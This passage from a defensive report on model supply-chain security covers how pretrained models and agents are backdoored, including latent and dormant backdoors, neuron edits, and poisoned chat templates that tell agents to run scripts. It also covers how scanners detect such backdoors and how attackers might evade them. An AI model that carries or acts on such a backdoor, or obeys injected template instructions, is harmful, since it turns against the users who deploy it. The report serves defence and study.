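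Most of the results above come from the people who designed the attacks and chose the tasks and settings. The few reruns by other researchers gave lower numbers. Zhan and colleagues adapted P-Trojan to their 7B coding agent and, on the earlier division of the data, measured 52% after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor and 80% for their own method. Jin and colleagues tried two older attacks that also aim to activate during fine-tuning, FAB and Hibernated Backdoor, and measured 22% and 12% on the aerial photographs. These reruns are not neutral either, because researchers with a competing attack have little reason to tune someone else's carefully.

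### What has turned up in public models

In all these experiments, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. There is much less evidence about backdoors in public models, and the largest recent search was for something other than such backdoors.

On 26 November 2026, the security site Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports five malicious models from two actors, downloaded 2,428 times in total. All five were GGUF files, a common format for running language models on a personal computer. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the title's "2400+ victims" is an upper limit.

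The attackers hid malicious content in two places outside the weights. An actor called Mir2k put a Windows remote-control program at the end of the file, after the weights, where the model-loading software never reads. The other place was the chat template, a small program stored with the model that formats each conversation as input text. Mir2k later changed the templates so that the model's replies would include a request for users to run a command that unpacked the hidden program. When a trigger phrase appeared, the second actor's templates inserted a false instruction telling an agent to download and run a script.

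To a user, that last attack looks just like a backdoor, but it is in the template rather than the model's weights. Switching to an unmodified template would remove it. A developer who retrained every weight but kept the modified template would still have the attack.

A learned backdoor consists only of weights, so a scan for extra programs or suspicious instructions can't find it. Malspark's tool checks for hidden data and poisoned templates without running the model. It can also rebuild a "clean" file, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain. Running the models wouldn't reliably reveal a backdoor either, because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out, backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. The count of five repositories in 3.27 million therefore covers only one kind of tampering that was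 still online on one day, and it can't be used to estimate how common learned backdoors are.

Microsoft published two further pieces of research in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how attackers can use poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) to hijack coding agents and run commands on somebody else's machine, which is known as remote code execution. Zhan and colleagues simulated this kind of harm, which makes a backdoor in a coding agent more serious than one that mislabels a photograph. However, showing what a poisoned checkpoint can do is not evidence that attackers have released one.

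Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can put a hidden backdoor in a capable agent model. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) adds that the technique, called Lazarus, needs no retraining. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents can detect such edits in the weights. Such agents might eventually be used to search public models for this kind of tampering, though a backdoor that training has spread across many weights may be much harder to detect.

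## Would the preventions listed in ML07 stop the attack?

The preventions listed in ML07 would mostly fail to stop the attack if the backdoor is already in the model when the firm downloads it. Of the five preventions for ML07 in OWASP's *Machine Learning Security Top 10* (2023), two concern training data, one separates environments, and one limits the influence of individual training records. The fifth, regular security audits, could catch a backdoor, but only if the auditors test the model itself. All five can help against other attacks that fit ML07's loose definition.

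### Monitored and trusted training data

OWASP recommends monitoring and updating the training datasets and using secure, trusted ones, but does not specify whose datasets it means. This is good advice for the publisher of the teacher model. A publisher who checked the labels might notice that dozens of different people in green glasses all had the same name, and could remove those photographs before training.

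The firm with the office doors can check only its own photographs, which are genuine and correctly labelled. Yao and colleagues list this as an advantage of their attack, because scanning clean data can't reveal the backdoor. The OWASP AI Exchange also notes that quality control on data has to happen before or during training, so it can't repair a model someone else has already trained.

Updating the data can even help the attacker. Enrolling a new head of security could complete a latent backdoor, and further training could activate a dormant one.

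The firm could ask the publisher for evidence that the teacher's training data was trustworthy. This would help if the publisher is honest but someone else might have poisoned the data. A malicious publisher can lie, and may not need a poisoned dataset, since the Lazarus technique plants a backdoor by editing a few neurons.

### Model isolation

OWASP's example of isolation is keeping the training and deployment environments separate. This could stop an intruder who has broken into the firm's training servers from replacing the model that controls the doors. Isolation therefore helps if the attacker does the final training and still has to get the resulting model into the victim's system.

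An inherited backdoor crosses the same boundary through transfers the firm has authorized. The firm brings the teacher model, which contains the backdoor, into its training environment, builds the student from it there, and deploys the student with the backdoor still in it.

Other kinds of isolation could limit the damage. The Exchange suggests testing models from less trusted sources in an isolated environment and watching for suspicious system calls and network activity. This can expose malware in a model file, but probably not a learned backdoor, which does nothing without its trigger. Restricting the deployed model is more useful. A backdoored coding agent can't upload credentials if it has no access to them, and an intruder who fools the camera still can't get in if the door also requires a badge. The Exchange lists limiting the effect of unwanted behaviour as a control against poisoned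 models from suppliers, but ML07 doesn't mention it.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the outcome of training. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible finished models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. With ε = 0.1, adding one photograph can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.11. The usual method for neural networks limits how far each example can move the weights in a training step, then adds random noise. This method normally meets a slightly weaker version of the definition, which allows a small extra probability of failure.

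Both sides of the inequality start from the same downloaded weights, so the guarantee doesn't cover what those weights already contain. A training procedure that ignored the firm's photographs and returned the downloaded model unchanged would be perfectly private, with ε = 0, and would leave any backdoor intact. In realistic training, the noise might happen to damage a backdoor in the layers the firm trains, but it would never reach the frozen layers, where a latent backdoor sits.

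Differential privacy can help if the attacker has slipped a few poisoned records into the training data. Suppose that training without those records has a 1% chance of producing a model that admits the intruder. With ε = 0.1, one poisoned photograph could raise that chance to at most 1.1%, and 20 could raise it to at most 7.4%. With 50, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A publisher might get some protection this way against a small poisoning attack, but a publisher who is the attacker would have no reason to use differential privacy.

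*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), lists differential privacy as a mitigation for model inversion, in which an attacker extracts sensitive training data from a finished model. The technique is better suited to that purpose than to stopping a transfer learning attack.

ML07 also lists a breach of confidential training data among its impacts. A backdoor that opens a door reveals nothing about the photographs used in training, but the 2023 paper by Tian and colleagues on property inference describes an attack that would explain this impact. The attacker manipulates a pretrained model so that some of its internal features behave differently for inputs with a chosen property, such as photographs of a particular person. If the victim's training data includes such inputs, fine-tuning changes the downstream model in a recognisable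 way. An attacker with access to that model can infer whether the person was in the data.

The attack reached an AUC above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is the probability that the attacker gives a higher score to a randomly chosen model trained on data with the property than to one trained on data without it. OWASP may not have had this attack in mind, but it is a way for a manipulated teacher to expose a student's data.

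Differential privacy could help because the secret is in the data the firm itself trains on. If the property depends on a single record, the definition above limits the attacker's AUC to e^ε / (1 + e^ε), whatever the attacker did to the starting weights, which is 0.73 for ε = 1. But the firm has about twenty photographs of each employee, and the guarantee weakens with each additional photograph. Even with ε = 0.1 per photograph, the limit for all twenty is 0.88, and with ε = 1 it is practically 1. The firm would have to treat all of one person's photographs as a single record, which requires more noise and would probably reduce accuracy on such a small dataset. That still wouldn't hide a property of the whole workforce, such as the proportion of women.

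### Security audits

An audit that covers only passwords, permissions and software updates may reveal that too many people can overwrite the firm's model files, but not that the model already had a backdoor when the firm downloaded it. OWASP says the purpose of audits is to identify and address vulnerabilities in the system, which is broad enough to include tests for backdoors. The value of this prevention therefore depends on how good those tests are.

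Yao and colleagues tried four defences against the latent backdoor on their face-recognition task, where the infected student had a clean accuracy of about 92%.

| Defence | Method | Effect on the attack | Effect on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | For each class, search for a small change that makes the model assign every image to it | The recovered pattern differed greatly from the real trigger | None, as it only inspects the model |
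| Fine-Pruning | Remove the least useful neurons, then fine-tune on clean data | Success began to decline after the removal of 25% of the neurons | Eventually below 11.5% |
| Blurring | Blur every image before the model classifies it | Success below 20% with enough blurring | Below 65% at that point |
| Fine-tuning more layers | Train some layers that the attacker advised the user to freeze | 0% once training included any layer before the trigger's | Fell as the user trained more layers |

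Neural Cleanse needs the target's label, so an auditor can't use it on the teacher, which lacks that label. Yao and colleagues suggest that it failed on the student because it searches for a path from the image to the final label, while the attacker's manipulation ends at an intermediate layer. Their measure of failure is a little harsh, because an auditor doesn't need to find the attacker's exact trigger. Any small pattern that sends every face to one employee would be suspicious. The paper gives no figure for whether the target class stood out in this way.

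Only the last defence was practical, and ML07 doesn't list it. The firm doesn't know which layer the attacker chose, so the safest response is to train every layer. With few photographs, though, the student may then fit them too closely and do worse on new ones. Yao and colleagues suggest simulating the attack on the downloaded teacher to find the earliest layer an attacker could use, then fine-tuning from there. Some later attacks still work even after full fine-tuning.

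Besides pruning and fine-tuning, the Exchange describes Selective Amnesia. This method first fine-tunes the model on clean data with random labels, so that it forgets both its task and the backdoor, and then restores the task with correct labels. According to the Exchange, this can work with clean data equal to as little as 0.1% of the original training set and without knowledge of the trigger. The Exchange gives no results for latent backdoors.

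ML07 also suggests an ensemble of models that check one another. The students would have to come from independent teachers, because if the firm built five students from the same teacher, all five could inherit the same backdoor and give the same wrong answer.

### Scanning language models for backdoors

Auditors of language models have newer tools. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft backdoor scanner that needs the model's files but doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the training examples used to implant the backdoor.

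The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Many of these outputs repeat training examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then picks out recurring text fragments as candidate triggers and puts each one in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to produce three signs: the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the model's answer moves away from the normal one. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

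It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. In one of those five, the text it found didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. This is one reason to think an exact match was too strict a test for Neural Cleanse.

The test produced no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a 25% chance of passing. The false-alarm rate matters greatly when scanning a whole model hub, because even a 1% rate would produce more than 32,000 false alarms across the 3.27 million repositories that Malspark scanned.

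The detection rate may also be lower outside the laboratory. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of the 47 backdoored models, using two tasks adapted from *Sleeper Agents*, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters. The scanner assumes that the trigger is fixed and that the model will reveal it. It would probably miss the backdoor in *MetaBackdoor*, whose trigger is the length of the input, and a backdoor that stays dormant until the model is fine-tuned. An attacker who knew about the scanner could also train the model to ignore near-misses of the trigger. An auditor still has to decide what kind of bad behaviour to measure, because the last step used different scores for fixed phrases and insecure code, even though the method in principle needs no knowledge of the attacker's goal.

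In the same paper, Microsoft's scanner had a detection rate of 83% on 12 backdoored Llama models, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, two rival detectors. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and both rivals scored lower than in their original papers. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences and warns that it may miss some kinds of backdoor, such as triggers inserted to fingerprint a model. The researchers haven't tested it on models that handle more than text, so the security firm's face-recognition model is outside its scope.

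Other detectors focus on LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that people share to adapt a language model without distributing the whole model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a method that inspects an adapter's weights without running it, assuming that a backdoor leaves unusual patterns in them. For example, it calculates how much of the adapter's effect is concentrated in a few directions, and it flags adapters that differ from the norm. The researchers tested it on 500 adapters. The method suits screening a hub because it needs neither test prompts nor a trigger. However, an unusual adapter isn't necessarily malicious, and an attacker might learn to make a backdoored one look ordinary.

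CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published in November 2026, announces a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security products, so outsiders need to confirm its results before a buyer relies on them.

Switching a backdoor off is a separate problem. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether steering could switch off the backdoors in 16 language models. Steering means pushing a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. A direction based on a published method for detecting sleeper agents worked no better than random directions. One based on the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger. A scanner that recovered it might make this approach more practical.

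### Signatures, provenance and the advice in ML06

The firm can also act before it downloads a model. Provenance records show where a model came from and how it was made, including the earlier models and data used. A digital signature ties these claims to an identity and reveals later changes to the files.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains how this works for a model made up of many files. The publisher calculates a hash (a short fingerprint) of each file and signs the list of hashes. The user decides whether to trust the signer, checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. If an attacker has changed even one weight since the signing, the hashes won't match. The Exchange describes a standard for model signing as still in preparation, but OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, has since released a specification called OMS.

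Signing works well against an attacker who tampers with somebody else's teacher, as long as the publisher signed the model before the tampering. An insider could alter a model between training and publication, so CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible. But an attacker who publishes a new teacher can sign the backdoored model themselves, and every check will succeed. CoSAI acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance or robustness, and the Exchange warns that provenance claims can be false or incomplete.

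Signatures still make it harder for a malicious publisher to pose as a well-known one. They also help a firm with good records find every student it built from a teacher that turns out to have a backdoor. CoSAI's scheme lets other parties sign claims about a model's properties as well. For example, an independent laboratory could scan a file for backdoors and sign the result. Users would then know that the result applied to their exact copy, though the scan could have missed a backdoor.

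ML06 comes closer to this approach than ML07 does. In draft v0.3, its advice on package signatures and vetted repositories applies when something enters the firm from outside, which is also when an inherited backdoor arrives. But the advice is written for software packages, and some of it doesn't carry over to models. A code review can't find a backdoor in weights, and a repository that vets models relies on the same imperfect detectors as everyone else. ML06 is a better guide to choosing and checking a supplier, but it doesn't cover how to test the teacher or how many layers to fine-tune.

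There is still a reasonable case for ML07. It is part of a draft overview for a broad audience, and it claims only that each prevention "can help". Clean data and protected training servers are the right place to start for readers who do their own pretraining. A large company may be both publisher and user, with one team building the teacher and another adapting it. An experienced auditor could read "regular security audits" as including everything from signature checks to backdoor scans.

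That defence works less well for the firm with the office doors, which is the kind of user that benefits most from transfer learning. The firm could fully follow the first four preventions and still deploy the backdoor. The fifth would help only if the firm already knew to test both the downloaded model and, after fine-tuning, the student model. ML07 recommends neither test.
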